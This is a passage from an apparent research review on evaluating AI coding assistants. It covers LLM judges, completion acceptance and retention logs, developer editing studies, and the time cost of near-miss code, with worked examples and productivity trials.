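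A sample of 450 completions that three people also scored is better evidence. The judge's score was more than two points away from the human average in 50 cases, and too high in 31 of those. In 19 of the 31, it had missed a subtle logic error, such as an off-by-one boundary or a reference to the wrong variable. In the other 12, it had rewarded code that nobody asked for. We can't work out how often the judge missed subtle errors without knowing how many of the 450 completions contained one. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) similarly reports that 37% of its judges' wrongful approvals came from bugs they had not caught, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly required.

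Newer models do much better when asked only whether code meets its requirements. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 612 short programs with known bugs and 424 that were supposed to be correct. One of the buggy programs, a greatest common divisor function with two arguments swapped, is a clear near miss. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs.

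Their more common mistake was to reject good code. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, and 16.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Many of those programs had real bugs that the benchmarks' tests had missed. With corrected labels, the figures fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which Farrag set out to replicate, had found far higher rejection rates. By Farrag's calculation, its five older models rejected on average 41.9% of programs labelled correct with the short prompt and 60.7% with the long one.

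The two sets of results are compatible. Farrag's models were given a written requirement for each short function and asked a yes-or-no question about correctness. The *DevBench* judge was an older model that had to infer the purpose from surrounding code and was asked about helpfulness. An evaluator should therefore ask about correctness separately from helpfulness and run tests wherever they exist.

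In 93.1% of the reviews that rightly rejected a buggy program, the model's proposed fix passed the task's tests. Even a reliable rejection gives the program no partial credit, but an evaluator could assign some by measuring the distance from the failed code to that fix, provided that the fix changes no more than necessary.

### Whether a higher score means more help

All these methods are meant to predict how much a model's code will help someone. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this directly by giving 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without a model, and the rest used either code completion or chat from one of seven models. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in.

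Participants without a model averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those with CodeLlama-34b 64 seconds less, and those with GPT-4o 60 seconds less. Those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model reliably changed the number of tasks completed.

Better benchmark scores did tend to go with faster work, but the gains were out of proportion:

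| Chat models compared | Higher HumanEval score | Faster work (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b over CodeLlama-7b | 19% | 22.8% (2.8 to 38.7) |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34b | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2 to 24.6) |

The intervals are wide because each group had only about 25 to 35 people. The type of task may explain part of the mismatch. With a model, participants spent about 26% less time on data manipulation and about 17% less on editing existing code, but 11% more on algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval itself.

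Acceptance rates were no better a guide. Programmers accepted 5% of completions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% from CodeLlama-7b, even though they worked faster with the larger model. Many complained that the larger model's suggestions didn't fit the surrounding code.

Developers' preferences also differ from test results. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed developers two completions from different models in their own editors and recorded which one they accepted. The ranking of ten models based on these 11,604 choices had correlations of between −0.15 and 0.10 with three standard benchmarks. Its correlation was much higher (0.62) with a ranking based on people's choices between chat answers to coding questions. Correlations over ten or fewer models are imprecise, but those in other comparisons are also modest. The correlation was 0.43 between the human-vote rankings in *BigCodeArena*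 (2025) and a test-based benchmark, and 0.32 between *EDIT-Bench* (2025), which scores models on edits that real users requested, and SWE-bench.

The most recent evidence comes from everyday work with much stronger models. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes that someone has to merge into the project) of 297 Fable users with those of 8,908 developers who never used Fable. Access to Fable raised the share merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Across five other model upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

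Merging is a weak test of quality here. More than nine in ten pull requests were merged anyway, and in a sample of 2,019, the people who opened them merged 95% themselves. A better model could save its user an hour of repairs without changing either number. Hua also looked at projects' automated checks, which don't depend on who merges the change. After an upgrade, the share of pull requests with a failed check changed by 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.0. Developers may have given the newer models harder work, which would hide an improvement.

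## Measuring what developers accept, edit and delete

Completion tools log how programmers respond to suggestions during ordinary work, which gives researchers far more data than an experiment can. The completion model in the code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day. The logs yield two main measures, neither of which shows whether the code is correct. Acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that the programmer inserts into the file, and retention is how much of an accepted suggestion is still there after a given time.

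### From a shown suggestion to a log entry

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes what GitHub Copilot logged during its free preview. Copilot counted an "opportunity" whenever the cursor was in a place where a completion might be appropriate. It recorded whether it showed a suggestion and whether the programmer accepted it. It also checked, at four points between 30 seconds and 10 minutes after acceptance, whether the suggestion was still in the file, unchanged or "mostly unchanged" (an edit distance of less than 33%).

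These are the average counts for 2,047 users over four weeks in early 2022:

| Event | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Opportunity for a suggestion | 13,085 |
| Suggestion shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 |

Users accepted 504 of the 1,872 suggestions shown, or 27%. Ten minutes after acceptance, 48% of the accepted suggestions were unchanged and 76% were mostly unchanged, so users had made small edits to 28%.

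Most repaired near misses would be in that 28%. Suppose Copilot suggests the 105-character body of near miss A. The 8-edit repair changes about 8% of the text, so the repaired code counts as mostly unchanged. But so does a correct suggestion in which the programmer renames a variable. If the programmer never notices the fault, near miss A counts as unchanged, the best possible result.

Other tools define acceptance differently. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified editor plugin that records an acceptance when the user presses Tab. The plugin records a rejection if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so it may log a rejection when a programmer spends 12 seconds studying a long function. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) excludes suggestions that were displayed too briefly before users rejected them, which raises its acceptance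 rate. Hivel, which sells software that tracks Copilot use, counts accepted lines instead of suggestions, including lines the programmer later deletes. Its documentation calls the resulting rate a measure of adoption, not quality.

The acceptance rate also depends on how often the tool makes suggestions. In September 2025 Cursor announced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted almost exactly as many as before, with fewer interruptions.

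Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could raise its acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other. A programmer who used to accept one suggestion in four might then accept two in five, which raises the rate from 25% to 40% without adding any more code to the file.

Counts per user avoid some of these problems, because they fall when a tool shows too little. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a live experiment that removed Copilot's separate completion model and used a model built to predict edits for completion as well. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 22%, and the number of accepted characters still in the file 30 seconds later fell by 19%. The combined model was then trained further on completion.

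### Acceptance rates since 2022

Most published acceptance rates for large deployments are close to 30%. ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted* gives figures for Copilot at its launch in 2022 and a year later. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports the rate among more than 400 developers at the software company ZoomInfo. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives the newest rate, which is for the cloud-based completion in JetBrains editors.

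The results in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) imply a much lower rate. The data come from an internal tool at a large technology company. This is a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who studied failed patches.

| Tool | Date | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot preview | early 2022 | 27% | Ziegler and colleagues |
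| Copilot at launch | mid-2022 | 26% | ITPro |
| Copilot | 2023 | 30% | ITPro |
| Copilot at ZoomInfo | reported 2025 | 33% of suggestions, 20% of lines | *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* |
| JetBrains cloud completion | January 2026 | about 30% | *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* |
| Internal company tool | reported January 2026 | about 10% | Jiang and colleagues |

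Code models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, but these rates barely changed. GitHub reported a 12% higher acceptance rate for the completion model it released in October 2025, but that would raise a rate of 30% only to about 34%. The rows cover different tools and users, so they don't show a trend for one product, but the rates should have risen more if they closely tracked correctness.

Acceptance rates may have stayed flat partly because tools already filter out most of what they generate. JetBrains shows only a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. If a better model lets the tool show suggestions in harder places, users may get more help while the acceptance rate stays the same.

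The acceptance rate also varies with the user. In the 2023 figures, developers who had been most active on GitHub before adopting Copilot accepted 26.2% of suggestions, while less active developers accepted 31.9%. During the 2022 preview, users in the United States accepted 21.2% during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found in a regression that the time itself had little effect. People who mostly coded at weekends had higher acceptance rates in general, and people who rarely coded at weekends accepted fewer suggestions than usual when they did.

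### Acceptance and felt productivity

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which usage measure best reflects whether Copilot helps people. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the preview and analysed 2,631 responses, 2,047 of which they could match to usage data. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." The researchers averaged the 12 ratings to score perceived productivity.

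Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with that score of all the usage measures:

| Usage measure | Correlation with felt productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of shown | 0.17 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of accepted | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of accepted | 0.00 |

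The last two rows matter most for near misses. Users who kept accepted suggestions intact felt no more productive than users who changed or deleted much of what they accepted. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that a suggestion that serves as "a useful template to tinker with" may be at least as valuable as a correct but obvious line. Bird and colleagues take the result to mean that people feel more productive when they accept suggestions, even if they have to edit them.

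The data also fit other readings. The correlations compare users, not individual suggestions. People who like Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate it higher, even if no edited suggestion helped them. Retention figures also mix repairs with ordinary development, since a programmer may rewrite a line because it was wrong or because the rest of the program has changed. Even acceptance rate, the best predictor, is a weak one. Its correlation of 0.24 means that it accounts for about 6% of the variation in felt productivity, which may itself differ from the time people save.

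### Accepting code that is wrong and rejecting code that is right

Finding out why programmers accept suggestions requires watching them work. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers, 15 of them from academia, who thought aloud while using Copilot on tasks such as a chat server and a text puzzle. The researchers found that the programmers moved between two modes. In acceleration mode, they knew what to write next and wanted Copilot to type it for them. In exploration mode, they didn't know how to proceed and used suggestions to find out.

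Programmers in acceleration mode judged suggestions by their shape. They looked for the function names and control structures they had in mind and quickly dismissed anything else. One participant who wanted recursion rejected a suggestion because it used a loop, although a loop can be just as correct. Another dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Several said long suggestions broke their concentration because they felt compelled to stop and read them. Three had turned Copilot off before the study, partly because it distracted them. A log would record rejections made for these reasons in the same way as rejections of broken code.

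The same programmers accepted a near miss if they could see the repair at once. Copilot suggested that one participant call `handshake()`, which didn't exist in the project. The participant accepted the line, checked the name, and changed it to `do_dh_handshake()`, apparently without losing concentration. Only the name was wrong, and the participant already knew roughly what the line should be.

Programmers who were exploring had lower standards for accepting code. One accepted a 40-line block, saying, "It's close enough to what I want that I can modify it." Another wanted to see what Copilot would produce and edit it afterwards. Several accepted a suggestion only for its control structure. One of them inserted a 15-line Rust `match` statement, which chooses between cases, and then deleted the code inside every branch. That suggestion counts as accepted but poorly retained, even though the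 programmer got what they wanted from it.

Small faults also did the most damage during exploration. One participant accepted code that opened a file in read-only mode, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The fix was probably a one-line change, but the participant couldn't find the error, spent a long time adding code to flush the file, and never finished the task. Another participant said that generated code was harder to debug than code they had written and understood themselves. People working on an unfamiliar task are therefore more willing to accept a near miss and less able to repair it.

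The sample was small, and only nine of the 20 had used Copilot before, so the study can't show how common each behaviour is. More recent research suggests that people often accept code before checking it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites earlier findings that developers insert code and put off validating it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) used incorrect suggestions to check students' attention. Students accepted 18.4 suggestions on average, 17.1 of them with the Tab key. Those who used Tab at higher rates did worse on the checks, so some acceptances evidently involved no judgement about the code.

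### Predicting acceptance without looking at the code

Jiang and colleagues predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion almost entirely from information other than the suggestion itself, which suggests that acceptance does not mainly reflect a suggestion's quality. They used about 66,000 suggestions logged over six months from 113 developers on 12 projects. They trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the log and tested it on the remaining 20%.

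The researchers began with dozens of features and kept 12 that differed between accepted and rejected suggestions and did not duplicate one another. Eleven describe the recent history of the developer or the project, such as the number and share of suggestions the developer had accepted, the length of the suggestions, and the time between them. The twelfth is the editor's version, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the model's version because the company kept the model's version confidential.

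The final list included no features of the individual suggestion. Length, generation time and similarity to the preceding code differed too little between accepted and rejected suggestions. Two suggestions shown to the same developer within minutes of each other would therefore get nearly the same prediction, even if one was correct and the other was near miss A.

The network correctly predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion 97.3% of the time, but a program that always predicted rejection would have been right about 90.5% of the time. This is because developers rejected most suggestions. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that they accepted about 9.5% of those in the test set. The company's existing filter (57.4%) and a language model given the same features (86.4%) were both less accurate than always predicting rejection. On a second test set with equal numbers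 of accepted and rejected suggestions, where always predicting rejection would score 50%, the network scored 92.2%, so it was doing more than predicting the more common outcome.

The researchers propose hiding suggestions that the network predicts a developer will reject. Out of 1,000 suggestions, a filter with the reported error rates would show about 96, and developers would accept 82 of those. It would hide 13 that they would have accepted. The acceptance rate would rise from about 10% to 86%. Developers would get slightly less code from the tool, but it would interrupt them far less often, which may well be worth the loss.

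Removing the editor version from the 12 features reduced accuracy the most (by 7.4 percentage points), followed by removing the developer's past acceptance ratio (6.5 points). Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer editor versions. The company says this is because its model, trained on older data, became less suited to newer libraries. If so, quality would matter after all, but at the level of the whole tool.

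But the version may also identify particular teams or periods. Acceptances must have been heavily concentrated in certain combinations of developer, project and version for a network to predict them this well without using the suggestion as input. Such concentration is unusual enough that the result needs to be replicated at another company before anyone treats it as a general fact about programmers.

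### What happens after acceptance

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked how developers changed completions after accepting them. Their dataset, DECODE, comes from a Visual Studio Code extension that offered completions from 20 models, the newest from February 2025. The extension saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second, and the researchers located each completion's lines in the later versions and recorded the changes. The dataset contains 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers, who edited 5,831 completions. Three quarters of the pairs are in Python.

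Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes of accepting them, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. A language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the edit snapshots by type. Its labels matched the human raters' labels on 94% of a sample of 120 pairs.

| Type of edit | Share of snapshots | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes functionality | 56% | adding a method, changing a condition |
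| Improves quality | 14% | fixing a syntax error, adding a comment |
| Customises | 10% | renaming a variable, changing a printed text |
| Removes | 9% | deleting the completion or commenting it out |

The four shares add up to 89%. The classifier could also label code as unchanged, which probably accounts for most of the remainder.

Near misses fall under more than one of these types. One completion in the dataset ended a line with `quick_sort(right`, without the closing parenthesis. Adding that one character counts as a quality improvement, as do new comments and tidier spacing. The repairs to near misses A and B would count as changes to functionality, as would entirely new features. The 56% therefore does not measure how often the generated logic was wrong.

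At the end of the recorded edits, developers had usually kept almost all of the original text or almost none of it. This pattern and the types of edits they made differed little between stronger and weaker models, at least among those available by early 2025. The differences in edit types were statistically significant but tiny, with a Cramér's V of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

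Liang and colleagues conclude that developers expect generated code to be usable almost immediately and put little effort into adapting it. The quick deletions support the claim about expectations well, but the claim about effort is less certain.

To make sure that a later version still contained the completion, the researchers dropped versions that had become too dissimilar from the completion, but they kept complete removals. This excludes some heavily rewritten code, which would fall between "almost all" and "almost none", so the true pattern may be less extreme.

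Developers also didn't just keep or delete completions; they edited them substantially. The median completion had 97 characters, and the median edit distance from a completion to its final version was 329. Developer-written text made up at least 5% of the final code in 64% of cases. Much of this editing probably extended the completions rather than repairing them.

Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, studied a different kind of tool at Google. A developer selects code, types a short instruction such as "simplify this", and accepts or discards the model's proposed change. They analyzed four weeks of logs from early 2025, limited to people who had used the tool at least 24 times, and recorded what each developer did next in the same part of the code.

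| Next action | After accepting | After rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Delete something | 32.9% | 20.1% |
| Type something | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Send another request | 11.9% | 24.3% |
| Paste | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Cut | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Liang and colleagues add together the first two figures for accepted changes and report that about 1,000 Google developers edited the code directly 62% of the time and re-prompted the tool 12% of the time. Elsewhere they say that 60% of code from such prompts "requires manual alterations", a stronger claim than the logs support. The 62% is a share of follow-up actions, not of all accepted changes, because Nam and colleagues counted only cases where the developer did something else in the same part of the code within 10 minutes. The table omits cases where a developer accepted a perfect change and moved to another file.

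Some of the actions are also unrelated to a fault. A deletion may remove one character or the whole change, and a new request may be for the next task, such as documenting a function the tool has just written. The researchers examined about 130 pairs of consecutive requests for the same code, and in around half of the pairs the two requests were for different tasks.

### Why programmers seem to repair so little

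Dibia and colleagues' raters judged 42% of failed outputs at least somewhat useful as a starting point. In DECODE, developers abandoned nearly a third of the code they accepted within 15 minutes of accepting it. If near misses are so useful, it is unclear why developers delete so much and repair so little.

Some abandoned completions may never have been near misses. The raters judged code against a written task, but in DECODE only 697 of the 5,831 completions followed a comment describing what the developer wanted. The rest continued existing code, so the model had to infer the purpose. If it infers the wrong one, it can produce a flawless function that the developer doesn't need and sensibly deletes. Developers who were exploring may also have accepted code only to look at it more closely.

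Repaired near misses, on the other hand, are easy to overlook, because a small repair leaves most of the original text in place. DECODE measures how much remains by counting only deleted and replaced characters. Suppose again that the tool suggests everything below the header of `sum_even`:

| What the programmer does within 10 minutes | Copilot's log in 2022 | Original text remaining, by DECODE's measure |
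|---|---|---|
| Accepts near miss A and changes the last line | mostly unchanged | over 90% |
| Accepts near miss B and adds the missing condition | mostly unchanged | 100% |
| Accepts near miss B and never notices the fault | unchanged | 100% |
| Accepts the correct function and deletes it after a change of plan | neither | 0% |

The repair to B only inserts text, so the completion counts as fully kept by this measure. The completions that developers kept almost whole can therefore include correct code, repaired near misses and near misses that nobody has noticed. If most repairs were small, we would expect an all-or-nothing pattern.

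Copilot's 2022 data give a rough upper limit on how common repaired near misses were. After 10 minutes, users had lightly edited 28% of accepted suggestions, or about 8% of all suggestions shown. Near misses repaired by then can hardly have been more common than that, except in very short suggestions, where even a small repair changes more than a third of the text. The true share must be lower, because the 28% includes changes of name and style. The figure also doesn't cover faults that users found later or not at all.

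Developers probably also delete some suggestions because, unlike the raters, they have to find and repair the fault, and may reasonably expect that to take longer than starting again. After rejecting a change, the Google developers' most common next step was to type something themselves, and the second most common was to ask the tool again. About 7% of roughly 100,000 requests simply repeated the previous prompt.

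A better log would link each edit to what the programmer originally wanted, but that is hard to reconstruct. Nam and colleagues tried it for requests that developers had repeated word for word, a sign that the first result had disappointed them. They treated the code 30 minutes later as the result the developer had wanted. Automatic filters left 496 examples, which two of the researchers checked by hand. They kept only 107, because in the rest the developer had also made changes unrelated to the request.

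## Working out whether a near miss saves time

A near miss saves time if reading and repairing it takes less time than writing the code by hand, and if the programmer doesn't overlook the fault. Completion logs record what programmers kept, not how many minutes it cost them. The calculation itself is short:

saving = time to write by hand − time to read, find and fix − (chance of missing the fault × its later cost)

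The programmer spends time reading every suggestion, right or wrong. If a fault shows up after the programmer has moved on, someone loses more time, for example by tracing a wrong total in a report back to the function that produced it.

### The sum for both near misses

This example uses invented numbers to calculate whether near misses A and B save time. Suppose a programmer would take 90 seconds to write `sum_even` and takes 15 seconds to read a suggestion. Near miss A prints nothing, so the programmer notices the fault on the first run, then takes 5 seconds to find the last line and another 5 to fix it. Near miss B prints plausible totals. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the programmer misses its fault and loses 30 minutes to it later.

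| | Near miss A | Near miss B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time avoided | 90 s | 90 s |
| Reading | −15 s | −15 s |
| Finding and fixing | −10 s | left out |
| Chance of missing the fault × later cost | 0 | −720 s |
| Average saving | 65 s | −645 s |

A correct suggestion would have saved 75 seconds, so the fault in A reduces that saving by only 10 seconds. B loses the programmer almost 11 minutes on average, not counting any time spent finding and fixing the fault. The programmer usually notices the fault in B and still saves time, but in four cases out of ten the suggestion loses them nearly half an hour.

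The two repairs are almost the same size, at 8 and 10 characters. Doubling the time it takes to fix A would reduce the saving by 5 seconds, while halving the chance that B's fault goes unnoticed would reduce the loss by 360 seconds. The size of the fix therefore matters much less than whether the fault is easy to notice.

Whether a near miss saves time depends on how the code is used and tested, as well as on the code itself. A could stay broken for months in an overnight script whose output nobody reads, while B would fail within seconds if the project had a test for negative numbers.

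Programmers also make mistakes in code they write themselves. Someone who forgets negative numbers when reading B might have forgotten them when writing the function. If handwritten code had a 10% chance of the same hidden fault, dealing with that fault later would add 180 seconds on average to writing by hand, and B's average loss would fall to 465 seconds.

A tool can produce some suggestions like B and still be worth using. Suppose that out of 100 accepted suggestions, 80 are correct, 15 are like A and 5 are like B. Together they save 3,750 seconds, or about 38 seconds each. If instead 10 are like A and 10 are like B, the total falls to 200 seconds, so the tool saves almost no time even though 80% of its suggestions are still correct.

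### How long checking takes

In an early experiment, *Expectation vs. Experience* (2022), Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman had 24 participants program with Copilot and with an editor's ordinary autocomplete. Most preferred Copilot, largely because it gave them a starting point, but participants were not clearly faster with it. They had trouble understanding and debugging the generated code, which used up some of the time they saved on writing. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain in speed.

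For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar and three other researchers had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took up more than a fifth of the average session. Programmers often check code only after accepting it, so the pause before they press Tab is a poor measure of reading time.

Rejected suggestions take time to read too. At an acceptance rate of 30%, a programmer rejects about seven suggestions for every three accepted. If each rejection takes 3 seconds, the programmer spends about 7 seconds on rejections for every suggestion accepted. Completions that developers accept and soon abandon, as they did with 31% of those in DECODE, take more time than a glance and usually save no typing.

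Checking a suggestion more carefully takes time but makes the programmer less likely to miss a fault. Suppose the programmer spends an extra minute trying `sum_even` on unusual lists, including one with a negative even number. This reveals the fault in B, which takes 5 seconds to fix, so the suggestion saves 10 seconds instead of losing 645. But when a suggestion is correct, the extra minute uses up most of the 75 seconds it would have saved. With these numbers, and if every other suggestion is correct, the extra check saves time overall when more than about one suggestion in twelve is like B.

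### Repairing a fault that tests reveal

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave students near misses. The study covered 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Each student described in words up to five tasks, such as counting the negative values in an array, and GPT-4o mini wrote the code for each.

The researchers' software then ran the code against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the software asked the same model for five versions with a realistic bug and gave the student the first one that compiled but failed a test. One planted bug replaced `count++` with `count += 2`, so the program counted every negative value twice. Another made a function return `i + 1` instead of `i`. In about 7% of cases, none of the five versions both compiled and failed a test,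 so the student received the correct code.

Students could respond by editing the code or by sending a new prompt. These are their responses when the first code they received for a task was faulty:

| | Planted bug | Model's own failure |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Sent a new prompt first | 31% | 52% |
| Succeeded, among those who edited | 92% | 63% |
| Median size of the edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

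The study can't show how often students notice a near miss on their own, because the instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and the screen displayed a failing test. Many planted bugs were logic errors like the one in near miss B, but the tests made them as visible as the fault in A. The results therefore apply to finding and fixing a fault that students already know exists. They are encouraging for that part of the work, since even beginners usually succeeded, typically by changing a handful of characters. The researchers measured effort in characters changed and test runs, not minutes. Students ran their code 1.5 times on average when editing planted bugs and 2.2 times when editing the model's own failures.

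Pădurean and colleagues attribute the preference for editing to how close the code was to working. When only one line is wrong, students can see that a local repair is possible. The model's own failures more often came from misunderstanding the task, which a better description can correct. The students' prompts fit this explanation. After one of the model's own failures, 31% of the first follow-up prompts that the researchers classified changed the function's signature (its name, inputs and return type), and 28% extended the task description. After planted bugs, students more often gave the model hints about the fix.

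But other things may have contributed. The software could plant a bug only after the model had solved the task, so planted bugs came more often from easy tasks and from students who wrote clear prompts. When the researchers compared the two kinds of bug within each task, the preference for editing was clear in the two tasks that students solved most often, but not in the sorting and matrix tasks. New prompts also rarely finished a task, because the software put a bug into nearly every correct answer. A student who learned that on the first task had good reason to edit sooner on the second. The researchers don't attribute the difference to the type of bug.

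The model's own failures included near misses too. Half of the students who chose to edit a failed suggestion changed no more than 24 characters. Students probably chose to edit when the fault looked small, so that figure doesn't describe all the failures.

### Faults that nobody notices

The chance of missing a fault affects the result for B more than any other number, and it is the hardest to find evidence for. Logs can't record a fault that nobody saw, and a study that tells people about the bug can't measure how often they would have missed it. Tests provide partial evidence. A programmer who relied on HumanEval's tests alone would have accepted 3.4% of the wrong solutions that Wang and colleagues examined. Programmers often have fewer tests than HumanEval does, or none that cover the line they are writing.

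A second reader can lower the chance of missing the error in B. In Farrag's 2026 experiment, current models accepted only about 1% of short buggy programs when asked for a verdict. If the programmer's chance of missing the error fell from 40% to 1%, the expected time lost later would fall from 720 seconds to 18, and B would save 57 seconds, before subtracting the time spent on repairs and waiting for the verdict. This only works if the programmer writes down the full requirement, including the word "positive", which many people leave out of a comment above a function.

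The time lost later varies even more. A wrong total in a script that someone runs once may cause no further work, while the same fault in a payroll system could take days to fix. The broadest data come from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Faros followed 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

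A large percentage rise from a low starting point may amount to few hours, so these figures don't show that the losses outweigh the gains. They also don't isolate near misses. Bugs per developer would rise even if quality stayed the same, because each developer produces more code. Having more pull requests can't explain the rise in incidents per pull request, though having larger ones could.

The person who accepts a suggestion isn't always the one who has to deal with its faults. Sometimes that falls to colleagues who review the code, or to the maintainers who review agents' patches to open-source projects. A programmer who accepts B and moves on has saved 75 seconds of their own time, but that figure doesn't include the time others spend on B's faults.

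### Trials with experienced developers

A randomised trial can measure most of the time lost and saved together, by comparing how long similar tasks take with and without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known one and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

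According to the summary in *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted development, the 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects where they had worked for five years on average. They mainly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had predicted that it would make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

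According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), METR attributed the slowdown partly to the extra work of reviewing and correcting generated code. The paper also cites studies with better results for AI. Peng and colleagues found in a controlled experiment that Copilot substantially reduced the time programming tasks took, and Cui and colleagues found gains in companies, though the gains depended strongly on the context. The METR developers already knew their projects well, so AI could save them less writing and searching.

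METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
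| New developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to faster work, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because the trial was missing some developers and tasks. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. This left out the cases where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

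Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their times hard to record. Others left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. The first trial's 19% is therefore good evidence about early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code, but it is no longer a sound estimate of the effect of current tools.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated an overall speedup of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected to take much less time with AI, so developers may have some idea of where AI will help, even if they misjudge how much.

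Neither trial measures the effect of near misses separately. The task times include time spent writing prompts, waiting for the model and discarding useless code. They also stop when the developer finishes the task, so they leave out any time later lost to faults that got through. Some participants in the second trial said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI, and task times don't measure quality.

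### Novices and experts

An expert writes code quickly, so a suggestion has less typing to save. A novice has more to gain but takes longer to find a fault and is more likely to miss it. Here is the sum again for `sum_even`, with a new set of invented numbers and the same later cost of 30 minutes:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 600 s | 30 s |
| Reading | 60 s | 10 s |
| Finding and fixing A | 260 s | 8 s |
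| **Saving from A** | 280 s | 12 s |
| Chance of missing B | 80% | 10% |
| **Saving from B, before repairs** | −900 s | −160 s |

The novice gains far more from A than the expert does, but also loses far more from B. The expert gains so little from A that even a 10% chance of missing B is enough to cause a net loss.

The evidence fits parts of this pattern. AI slowed down METR's first group, who were experts working on familiar code. The Auckland students were novices, and most of them could repair a small fault once a test had exposed it. But only about 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to locate and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than the model's. In the study by Barke and colleagues, the participant who never found the read-only file error was working with code they didn't understand and had no failing test pointing to the line. These studies used different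 tasks and models, so they can't show how much more often a novice misses the same fault than an expert does.

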